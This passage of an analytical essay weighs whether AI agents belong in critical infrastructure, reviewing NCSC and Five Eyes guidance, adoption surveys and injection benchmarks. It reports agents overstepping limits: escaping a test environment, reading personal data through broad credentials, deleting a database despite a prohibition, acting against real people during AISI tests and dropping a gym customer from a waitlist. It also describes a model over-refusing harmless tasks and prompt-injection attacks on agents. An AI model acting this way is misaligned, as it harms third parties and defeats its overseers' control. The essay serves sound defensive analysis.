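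### What would have saved the procurement company

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker gains all of a procurement agent's access through a minor tool. The agent is authorized to use the payment system and carries out the attacker's carefully worded requests, so the attacker doesn't have to break into that system. Other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

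The agencies use the story to show the danger of excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. The table shows how their advice applies to the story.

| Advice | What changes in the scenario | Effect on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | People keep payments and contracts, and the agent at most drafts orders | Prevents it |
| Least privilege | The attacker cannot alter contracts, but can still approve purchases if that is the agent's job | Prevents part of it |
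| Use only vetted tools, and verify them regularly | The company removes the tool if it notices the compromise in time | May prevent it |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | A buyer stops a false payment if they check it against something other than the agent's account | May prevent it |
| Fresh credentials for each privileged action | The attacker cannot go on using an old permission | Limits it |
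| Monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports | The company discovers the fraud sooner | Limits it |
| Reversible actions | The company restores the old contracts, but may not recover money that has left its account | Limits it |

Least privilege, the agencies' preferred measure, does not fully prevent the loss. The company bought the agent to manage approvals, so the minimum access it needs includes the power to approve. Removing its other access limits the damage to what its job allows. To reduce the damage further, the company has to change the job.

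The low-risk rule would have changed the job only if the company had recognised that the task was risky. A purchasing manager could sincerely call approving routine invoices low-risk, since each one is small and the work is repetitive. But the risk comes from the standing power to approve invoices, which nobody can see by looking at one invoice. If an attacker gets 200 false invoices of £400 each through, the company loses £80,000.

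### Simplifying the process instead

The agencies also want organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before using an agent to automate a repetitive task, because cutting a process may carry less risk than automating it. CISA and its partners similarly advise operators of industrial plants to check whether an established technology meets the need before they turn to AI.

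The purchasing office that orders circuit-breaker seals could sign a yearly contract with one supplier at a fixed price. Ordinary stock software could then order more whenever fewer than 40 remain. Nobody has to read quotes, so a supplier cannot hide an instruction in one, and the software can only reorder seals. The company might miss a cheaper offer in March, but for seals the arrangement is probably still worthwhile.

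This advice applies whether or not safeguards for agents work. It will not help with tasks that are valuable because the incoming material varies, such as investigating a suspected break-in.

### Language models in industrial plants

CISA and its partners group their examples of AI in industry by the Purdue model, the standard model for dividing industrial systems into levels 0 to 5.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI that the agencies describe |
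| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move physical parts | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and screens for one process or production line | Early warnings of equipment faults |
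| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that manage production and store plant data | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and business data |

The agencies describe where companies "typically" use each kind of AI but don't require companies to follow that pattern. A system at one level can also affect systems at another. The agencies' examples for levels 4 and 5 include autonomous cyber defence of both business and plant systems. An agent doing that job would run on the business network but might block a connection that a level 1 controller needs.

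They also recommend favoring designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access back in, with one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks. This could turn the levels into a real barrier, since an agent at level 4 could read the plant's temperature records without being able to adjust the temperature. An attacker who took over the agent could still mislead the engineers who read its reports.

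The agencies warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." "Almost certainly" leaves room for an exception, but they do not describe one. They define "safety" as physical safety, so the warning does not cover a change to firewall rules, which they would class as security. The word "make" also leaves open whether a model may inform a person's decision, although the agencies warn in the same passage that false information could lead decision makers into unsafe operating conditions.

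They give the warning because they think AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible falsehoods. They treat prompt injection as a separate risk, so the case for the warning would be somewhat weaker if models became much more accurate, even if attackers could still hijack them. David C's argument depends on prompt injection and would no longer hold if developers solved that problem, even if models still made many mistakes.

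The principles permit many uses of AI other than making safety decisions. The agencies ask operators to "limit" AI's control of machinery when no person is in the loop, but do not forbid it. Where AI is changing the logic that controls a process, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person steps in. They also want the plant to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. A supervised model that adjusts a controller could comply with all this as long as it makes no safety decisions. That condition may be difficult to apply in a real plant, because an adjustment that raises output by increasing pressure also reduces the margin of safety.

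### The NCSC between May and August 2026

The NCSC's May post, which the magazine New Business reprinted, summarises the Five Eyes guidance and repeats that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. It also says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

Because of the "or", an agent fails the test if the organisation lacks any one of these abilities. Read strictly, the test might rule out every current agent, since the NCSC acknowledges in the same post that advanced AI is notoriously difficult to interpret and that agents' actions are even harder to explain. But the NCSC also encourages "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", so by "understand" it must mean something less than explaining why the model produced each step. It does not specify what would be enough, but a practical standard might be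 that staff can reconstruct what the agent did, which permissions it used and what it had read beforehand.

The test covers the organisation's abilities but not the stakes of the task. A well-staffed grid operator might pass it for an agent that switches breakers, while a bakery with no IT staff might fail it for an agent that orders flour. The NCSC also needs the low-risk rule because an organisation that monitors an agent perfectly may still be unable to undo what it does.

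On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways nobody had sanctioned, the NCSC published interim advice. It will replace this with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice as aimed mainly at organisations building environments for agents with significant autonomy. They should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then write down what the agent may do, including "red lines" it must not cross.

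Most of the advice is about containment. Organisations should always run an agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that controls which files, systems and networks it can reach. The NCSC ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on site. For particularly risky work, it regards an isolated environment, with all tools and information downloaded beforehand, as the most robust choice. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people can watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Staff must always be able to "pull the plug", which can mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

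The NCSC's emphasis did move from whether to deploy agents towards how to deploy them, most clearly in its advice for when the risk looks too high. In May, it said that an agent an organisation could not contain was not ready to deploy. In August, Turner reports, it advised organisations to add safeguards, such as classifiers and other technical controls, when the consequences of a failure exceed what they will tolerate. The August advice also covers systems that operate without any human review, though the NCSC wants human oversight for higher-risk uses. Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the software security company Checkmarx, welcomed this approach. His company builds agents, so it has a commercial interest in their use. He told Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that the right question was "not whether to use agentic AI" but how much autonomy a use has earned.

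However, the change is smaller than a comparison of the two posts suggests. The NCSC wrote the August advice for organisations that were already building places for agents to work and needed to know how to construct a sandbox. The reported advice does not withdraw the May test, and an organisation that asks how much autonomy a task needs may also find that it needs none. The measure of acceptable risk changed more clearly. The May post sets a fixed, if vague, limit of low-risk tasks, while the August advice refers to the organisation's own tolerance, which can be high when the harm falls on somebody else.

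Ministers still give "do not" advice, but they direct it at developers. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

### Who judges that a task is low-risk

Critics who favour non-deployment can object that the official position gives the deployer too much discretion. The Five Eyes agencies tell operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no threshold and ask nobody outside the organisation to confirm the result. The company that classifies the actions also gets the savings if it rates the risk as low. The AI Now Institute's ban by sector removes this discretion but also forbids harmless uses.

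The agencies' own procurement scenario shows how easily a risk classification can go wrong. The attacker gets in through a tool that the agencies describe as "low-risk". That description probably fit the tool's own function, but the tool was connected to an agent that could approve payments.

CISA and its partners provide a second example, apparently unintentionally. They describe a fictional company that considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk the assessment names is that the company might replace equipment too early. It requires reliable detection but does not list the risk that the system misses a fault and the generator fails while people depend on it. Early replacement costs the company money, but a missed fault could also harm its customers.

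Even a trivial task can affect someone who never agreed to the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied its guidance to a real case in which an AI assistant's user wanted a place in a gym class. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. The harm was tiny, but hardly anyone would have considered gym bookings risky beforehand.

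Deployers still have to rely on their own judgement because testing cannot yet replace it. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent may have more access, but they also write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A company that expands an agent's role after six months without a security incident may be relying on a period in which nobody attacked it.

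In the agencies' defence, someone has to apply any rule to particular systems, and a company's engineers know those systems better than a government office does. The objection is therefore stronger against letting the company make the final decision than against letting it do the analysis. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has suggested research into ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For instance, AI might analyse a program and show exactly which network calls it could ever make. An outsider could check such a proof, but it would not settle how much harm to other people is acceptable.

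### How much useful work is low-risk

People who want to use agents have the opposite complaint, that the rule excludes most of the work worth automating. Agents are useful because they can read varied material and act on it across several systems, but these abilities also make them risky. The "non-sensitive" condition narrows the choice further, since even a summary of internal meetings could fail it if staff discussed salaries or a fault at a substation. The advice to eliminate low-value processes may then remove some of the remaining tasks, so a company that follows all of this could end up using agents only for harmless, unimportant work that it can't eliminate.

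This is truer of some kinds of work than others. Dayos, the software company that scored its internal IT requests by severity and reversibility, lets its agent handle about 60 per cent of them on its own. Some of those may be riskier than Dayos thinks, but the figure suggests that routine office work includes many tasks that a careful company would call low-risk.

The complaint is more serious in cyber defence. ITPro reports that the NCSC has drawn up a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, and that the least risky actions are often just advising a person. An agent limited to advice cannot disconnect an infected machine overnight. Attackers need not care whether their agents break something, but defenders work on systems their own organisation depends on. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that attacks using AI will therefore grow while agentic defence might struggle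 to keep up. He wants defenders to plan around the constraints and keep improving security in the traditional way instead of waiting for agents to protect them.

The low-risk rule therefore leaves out the harm that caution can cause, because it is based only on what the agent might do and not on what might happen without it. The UK government will have to weigh both. It plans a national system of agentic cyber defence called Cyber Shield, and defending a country's networks is, as a whole, sensitive and not low-risk. The government could keep to the NCSC's advice by giving the agents only narrow jobs, such as sorting alerts for human analysts. If it lets them change live systems, it will have to show that those changes are low-risk or explain why it should make an exception to the rule.

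## The case for mitigation as the realistic path

People who want official advice to concentrate on safeguards have three arguments. The first is that organisations already use agents in high-stakes settings, so it is too late to ask whether they should. The second is that staying out is also risky, because attackers have agents too and the people who do the work now make mistakes. The third is that organisations that would ignore "do not deploy" might still follow advice on how to deploy safely. These arguments depend on different facts, so one can fail without affecting the others. If few power companies used agents, the first argument would be wrong, but an agent might still be the best way to catch an intruder on a power company's network.

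### Counting the tools that agents use

Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx summed up the argument that agents are already in use by dismissing the question of whether to use them. The Five Eyes agencies accept that agents are in use but do not accept his conclusion. They warn that the safeguards on agents in critical infrastructure and defence are insufficient, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*. The warning does not specify how many operators use agents or what the agents are allowed to do.

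Many AI agents connect to outside software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

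A language model then sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), those that analyse it (reasoning) and those that change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model's sorting 81 per cent of the time. Stein estimated stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein estimated use by counting downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

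Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the 16 months. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools, and servers for this work received 90 per cent of the downloads. Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but finance has many more than one would expect from its stakes. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

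Stein also found public tools for managing medication and navigating drones. But within high-stakes occupations, the tools usually do the less risky parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Health care, public safety and industrial work all fall into a leftover category with 5 per cent of the servers and 1 per cent of the downloads.

The 65 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Stein had download numbers only for whole servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a web-browsing server has twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading, each download adds twenty to the action count, even if the agent only reads. Stein also acknowledges that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies routinely use.

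The bigger problem is that the data cover only public tools. A utility that connects an agent to its control room is unlikely to publish the connector. Stein calls the findings a lower bound for this reason. The data show that agents increasingly have the means to act, but not how many do so in the settings where the AI Now Institute wants a ban.

The "medium-stakes" label may also mislead because it rates occupations without accounting for the workplace. A systems administrator at a bakery gets the same score as one at a grid operator, although a mistake at the grid operator could do far more harm.

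### What the surveys measure

Surveys can cover private deployments, but they count very different things. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, and separated organisations that were scaling agents from those still piloting or experimenting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses, but that survey asked about AI of every kind.

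Companies that sell technology or advice have produced other figures. OutSystems, a software company, commissioned the survey reported in Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*. The network equipment maker Cisco and the research firm Sapio surveyed industrial organisations (RCR Wireless, 2026). The consultancy Deloitte surveyed energy and industrial companies.

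| Survey | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents in at least one function | 40% (27% a year earlier) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Smaller organisations doing the same | 22% (almost unchanged) |
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses using any AI | 18% |
| OutSystems | Organisations using agents "in some capacity" | 96% |
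| Cisco | Industrial organisations running any AI in live operations | 61% |
| Deloitte | Energy and industrial companies that had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production | 26% |

OutSystems' figure is so high partly because a single trial in one office counts as "some capacity". OutSystems also surveyed IT leaders, who are more likely than most people to work somewhere that is running a trial.

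The McKinsey and Census figures are harder to reconcile, since 22 per cent of McKinsey's smaller organisations are scaling agents but only 18 per cent of US businesses use any AI. The two surveys cover different populations. McKinsey's "smaller" group includes companies with revenues of several hundred million dollars, while most US businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share of US businesses using AI rises to 32 per cent when they are weighted by number of employees. People who answer a consultancy's survey on AI are probably also keener on it than most. I trust the rise from 27 to 40 per cent among large companies more than either number alone, because any such bias was probably present in both years.

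Neither survey finds much use close to machinery. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 12 per cent of respondents report scaling agents in IT but only 3 per cent in manufacturing. The 3 per cent is a share of all respondents, including banks and law firms, so the share among manufacturers must be higher. Bonney and colleagues find that production, distribution and sourcing are the business functions least likely to use AI, and that 66 per cent of the firms with AI use it only to support tasks that people still do.

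Cisco's 61 per cent figure covers any kind of AI, including predictive models, which few opponents of agents object to, so it is weaker evidence to the contrary than it seems. Only 20 per cent of Cisco's respondents described their deployments as mature.

### Government programmes

Governments are the clearest example of high-stakes organisations that have announced plans to use agents. Their announcements often don't make clear whether an agent is already in use or whether it can act without a person's approval.

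The US defence department, now officially called the Department of War, has moved fastest. In December 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told its staff about GenAI.mil, a platform for writing and research initially built on Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The department later added a tool that lets all 3 million of its personnel build their own agents without writing code. Staff created over 100,000 agents in five weeks, according to an unnamed Pentagon source whom the Potomac Officers Club cites at second hand, though many of these may have been experiments. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives office tasks as examples, such as writing after-action reports and analysing financial data.

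Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, is much closer to the uses that critics worry about. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, including targeting options. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not "autonomously select or strike targets". The department also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so it is unclear how much commanders already rely on the system.

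The department says these agents assist and have no authority to act. If Davidovic is right that selecting and interpreting the information largely determines whom a military strikes, that limit is less reassuring here than it would be at a software company, where a person who reads a bad suggestion can discard it.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious civilian plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. He described AI as an "executive partner" that analyses, decides and executes. The Cabinet then approved teams to begin the work, and officials showed early agents for public services at a retreat, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform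 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials attended a workshop in August to start the programme's strategic track. The Cabinet approved the overall strategy and a shared platform for building agents only in November, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026).

So the UAE's 50 per cent is a target, and the government had spent much of the first seven months on preparation. It is also uncertain what would count towards the target. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said the government could reach 50 per cent if "AI-assisted" services count, particularly simple services with many users. He thought trust and accountability problems still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If AI-assisted services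 do count, a permit office where an agent drafts every letter and a clerk signs it could count as much as one where the agent decides.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cyber defence. It gave CISA 30 days to expand federal programmes that strengthen "AI-enabled defensive tools". CISA must also help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cyber security tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold the government will set. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, with voluntary industry collaboration, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

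The order doesn't tell anyone to let AI act on its own, though it can be mistaken for an instruction to put agents in power stations. It mentions AI agents only once, as something criminals might use. A month before the order, CISA had advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. CISA can follow both policies if the tools it promotes find weaknesses and people fix them. But a small hospital that receives a powerful model may well want the model to fix the weaknesses too, because the hospital has few people to do it.

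### The cost of staying out

The second argument builds on the complaint that the low-risk rule ignores the harm that caution can cause. If a waterworks refuses an agent and an ordinary intruder then cuts off its water supply, the waterworks has also harmed people who did not choose the risk. This argument does not depend on how many organisations use agents.

Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, bases the argument on speed in the trade magazine POWER. He writes that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while critical infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. Kent Breaux of the security company Proofpoint told Khaleej Times (*As AI agent use grows in the UAE*, 2026) that attackers had a "50-day advantage" and that nobody can react to something working "at machine speed".

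Some defenders already use agents. Aleksandar Valjarevic, chief executive of the UAE security company HelpAG, told Khaleej Times that the company put more than 20 agents into its security operations centre in six months. He thinks each agent should have a single task. Other agents supervise them, and a person remains accountable. The deployment is in cyber defence, one of the sectors where the AI Now Institute recommends a ban. But Valjarevic gave no figures for attacks stopped or missed. Breaux called the 50 days an estimate and didn't explain how Proofpoint reached it.

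A calculation with invented numbers shows what evidence the argument needs. Suppose a water company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a break-in that costs £20 million, an average loss of £2 million a year. An agent that can disconnect infected machines at night halves that chance and saves £1 million a year on average. But an attacker who hijacked the agent could use its access to stop the treatment works, which would cost £200 million. The agent is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a hijacking is below 0.5 per cent, because 0.5 per cent of £200 million is £1 million. The company can use past incidents to estimate the cost of a break-in, but can hardly use them to estimate the chance of a hijacking.

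Speed therefore counts both for and against deploying an agent. It increases the benefit, but it also makes a hijacked agent more dangerous, because the agent can do its damage before anyone is awake to stop it.

The argument is also weaker if the company has a third option, such as better ordinary security. Simonovich hopes that AI will find and close weaknesses before attackers use them, but most of his practical advice is conventional. He wants operators to install patches faster, divide their networks, allow only approved software to run, limit access and keep backups. These measures slow down an attacker's agent, and a company can take them without deploying its own. A fair comparison is between deploying an agent and spending the same money on these measures.

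The incidents that Simonovich cites support both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Simonovich treats this and similar incidents at Anthropic as near-misses that show what infrastructure operators will face. But he also thinks the attacks were unintended side effects of the agents pursuing another goal. A utility could reasonably conclude both that it needs better defences against agents and that it should be slow to install one.

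A shortage of staff makes agents more useful but also harder to oversee. A rural hospital with one IT technician has the most to gain from an agent that watches the network all night, but it has nobody to check the agent's permissions or notice that its reports have changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in the US government, where contractors built or helped build 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who built them. It concluded that agencies need lasting in-house expertise to oversee the vendors.

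Tinkoff and colleagues report on the benefits of AI for business in general. Eighty per cent of respondents say AI has made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attribute any of their organisation's profit to it, about the same as the year before. These figures are people's own estimates, they cover all AI, and they concern money. A hospital deciding whether to use an agent for defence would want to know whether similar hospitals with agents had fewer break-ins or shorter outages.

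The defender's argument is strongest for tasks where the agent needs little power. An agent can search a sealed copy of a company's own software for flaws and list them for an engineer. If the agent is wrong, the engineer wastes an afternoon or misses a flaw they would probably have missed anyway. Milanov and Khlaaf's attack on agents doing the same job shows why the copy should be sealed. To justify letting an agent change live systems, the defender has to show that the extra speed prevents more damage than a hijacked agent could cause.

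### Advice for those who will deploy anyway

The third argument is based on *harm reduction*, which means making a risky practice less harmful for those who continue it, whether or not anyone also urges them to stop. For example, some clinics give clean needles to people who inject drugs. The argument is that some utilities will use agents whatever officials recommend, and a document that says only "do not deploy" doesn't help those utilities reduce the risk.

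Travis Rosiek, public sector chief technology officer at the data security company Rubrik, comes close to this position in a column for SC Media. "Organizations should not pause AI adoption," he writes, but they cannot deploy autonomous tools without clear controls and recovery plans. He advises them to find out exactly which systems each AI tool can change, rehearse failures, and design controls as if an attacker were already inside.

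Rosiek goes further than harm reduction because he wants adoption to continue. A strict advocate of harm reduction could believe that nobody should put an agent in a control room and still tell an operator who does so to remove the agent's write access. The harm-reduction argument, if it succeeds, gives officials a reason to publish advice on safeguards, but it gives an undecided organisation no reason to deploy.

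The argument needs several factual claims:

1. Some organisations will use agents in high-stakes settings even if officials and researchers advise against it.
2. A good number of them would adopt safeguards if someone told them how.
3. Those safeguards prevent a worthwhile share of the harm.
4. Advice on safeguards does not persuade too many other organisations to deploy.
5. Adding "but you should not do this at all" would make the advice less effective.

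Only people who want to drop the recommendation not to deploy need Claim 5. Without that claim, officials can recommend both non-deployment and mitigation, as the Five Eyes agencies more or less do.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 interact, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 utilities will use agents regardless, and each would cause one unit of harm without safeguards. If half of them follow the advice and the safeguards halve the harm, the advice prevents 25 units. Suppose the advice also reassures some utilities that would otherwise have stayed out, and these newcomers all adopt the safeguards. Each newcomer adds half a unit of harm, so the advice does more harm than good if it attracts more than 50 of them. If the safeguards instead prevented 90 per cent of the harm, the advice would prevent 45 units and each newcomer would add a tenth of a unit, so the break-even point would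 rise to 450 newcomers.

Evidence from US federal agencies gives some reason to doubt claim 2. In 2025, the agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". The White House budget office requires agencies to describe their testing, monitoring and other safeguards for these uses. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. The reports cover AI in general, not just agents, and an agency may have good safeguards but poor paperwork. Still, if agencies don't fully answer a mandatory question about safeguards, voluntary advice may not reach as many deployers as the argument assumes.

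The comparison with needles is also imperfect because the two cases differ in who bears the risk. A person who injects drugs bears much of it, and so has a strong reason to take the clean needle. If a utility's agent fails, much of the harm falls on customers. The utility therefore has less reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect others, which weakens claim 2, and the customers might prefer a rule that prevented the deployment altogether.

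Most of the people quoted in favour of mitigation work for companies that profit from adoption. Rosiek recommends planning for recovery, and Rubrik sells data recovery software. Simonovich's employer sells security for industrial plants, and consultancies sell advice on how to deploy AI. They may be right, and they have experience that academics lack. But no one is paid when a company decides not to buy an agent, so many more people are paid to explain how to deploy agents than when not to.

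### Who makes adoption inevitable

Critics can reply that adoption looks inevitable partly because powerful people have decided on it. The UAE, for example, will judge government performance partly by the speed of adoption, according to Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* (2026). It has also enlisted nine technology companies to help train more than 80,000 employees, as Ata reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. A department that adopts agents under these conditions is following a policy that its makers could change.

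Whether deployment is inevitable therefore depends on who receives the advice. "Do not deploy" is nearly useless to a security engineer in a UAE ministry, who can't stop the programme and needs to know how to limit an agent's access. The Cabinet could follow that advice, and if ministers replied that agents were coming anyway, they would be using their own decision to justify itself. The same is true of a board that has ordered its managers to use agents.

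The lack of growth among smaller organisations is also evidence that adoption is not inevitable. The share of them scaling agents stayed at about 22 per cent over a year, while the share of large companies doing so rose from 27 to 40 per cent. Some smaller organisations may have tried agents and found the cost too high. Many of the rural hospitals and local utilities mentioned in the US executive order would count as smaller organisations, so an adviser who speaks to them now may still be able to influence their decision.

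Predictions of AI adoption have become more accurate, which strengthens the case for mitigation. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares what businesses expected with what they later reported. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. It now seems fair to assume that general use of AI will keep growing roughly as businesses expect.

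The dispute, however, is about high-stakes use, not general use. If the power company's only agent orders circuit-breaker seals, the company can truthfully tell a survey that it has an agent in production, and an analyst can report that agents are at work in critical infrastructure. Neither statement shows that an agent switches breakers or soon will. To show that it is too late for non-deployment, its opponents would need to count agents by what such companies allow them to do. The 1 per cent of downloads in Stein's leftover category and the 3 per cent for manufacturing are weak evidence, but they suggest that many operators have not yet decided whether to let agents do high-stakes work.

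## How far safeguards reduce the risk

An operator deciding whether to let an agent do high-stakes work needs to know how much risk safeguards would remove. People who favour mitigation assume that safeguards can remove enough and still leave the agent useful, and the security argument rests on the assumption that they cannot. Researchers have tested this mostly with two measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted injections in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The *task completion rate* is the share of ordinary jobs that the agent finishes, and the fall in that rate when a deployer adds a safeguard measures how much usefulness the agent loses.

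### Training and filtering

Training, filters and markers that label passages as data make a hijacking less likely, but they do not limit the damage if one succeeds. They reduce the agent's usefulness only a little because it keeps all its tools, though a filter will also block some harmless material.

Newer models resist attacks better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes an older test of 1,054 cases in which about one in four attacks on a GPT-4 agent worked. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models with AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 35 hostile goals. They divided the tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model, protected only by its own training.

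| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had almost as low a rate as Claude Fable 5, but it completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, which lowered its completion rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised a test full of traps and became cautious.

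None of the benchmark's 949 attack attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as an answer to the AI Now Institute. The benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and they cite a large exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Published defences have often failed against adaptive attackers. Even for attacks of the same kind as the benchmark's, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent.

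Filters have a similar record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. On AgentDojo, Task Shield let through 2.07 per cent of attacks, or about one in fifty, while the agent completed 69.79 per cent of its tasks. That rate might be acceptable for a bakery, but a grid operator has to assume that someone will try more than fifty times. The review calls training, filtering and similar measures "partial risk reduction, not a general solution", which seems right to me for any measure that depends on the model or a filter recognising an attack.

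### Limits on access and isolation

Least privilege and sandboxes have little effect on how likely an agent is to fail, but they limit the damage when it does. They do this whatever caused the failure, whereas a filter for injected instructions does nothing about an agent that goes wrong on its own. They also create some work for the deployer and remove some of the agent's abilities. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for every new capability.

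Most of the evidence comes from incidents in which limits on agents were missing or incomplete. Financial Express reported that on 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued a critical-severity advisory about agents that had exceeded their authorisation. AI models doing research and evaluation had entered live systems and read business records, including personal data, through exposed credentials and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. The affected organisations did not detect the access themselves. In separate cases, criminals used agents as tools, and the time from break-in to damage fell from days to hours.

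Ordinary access controls, such as replacing exposed passwords, would probably have prevented much of this. But the advisory collects cases in which those controls were absent, so it is weak evidence of how well they work when an organisation has them. Atul Arya, who runs the AI company Blackstraw, responded that "an instruction to the model is not a control". An example in the *Loss of Control Playbook* supports his point. A user had forbidden changes, but the agent still had permission to make them and deleted a database.

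The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a more surprising failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

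These agents were trying to complete the task that AISI had set, and nobody had hijacked them, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it for something else without breaking out of the sandbox.

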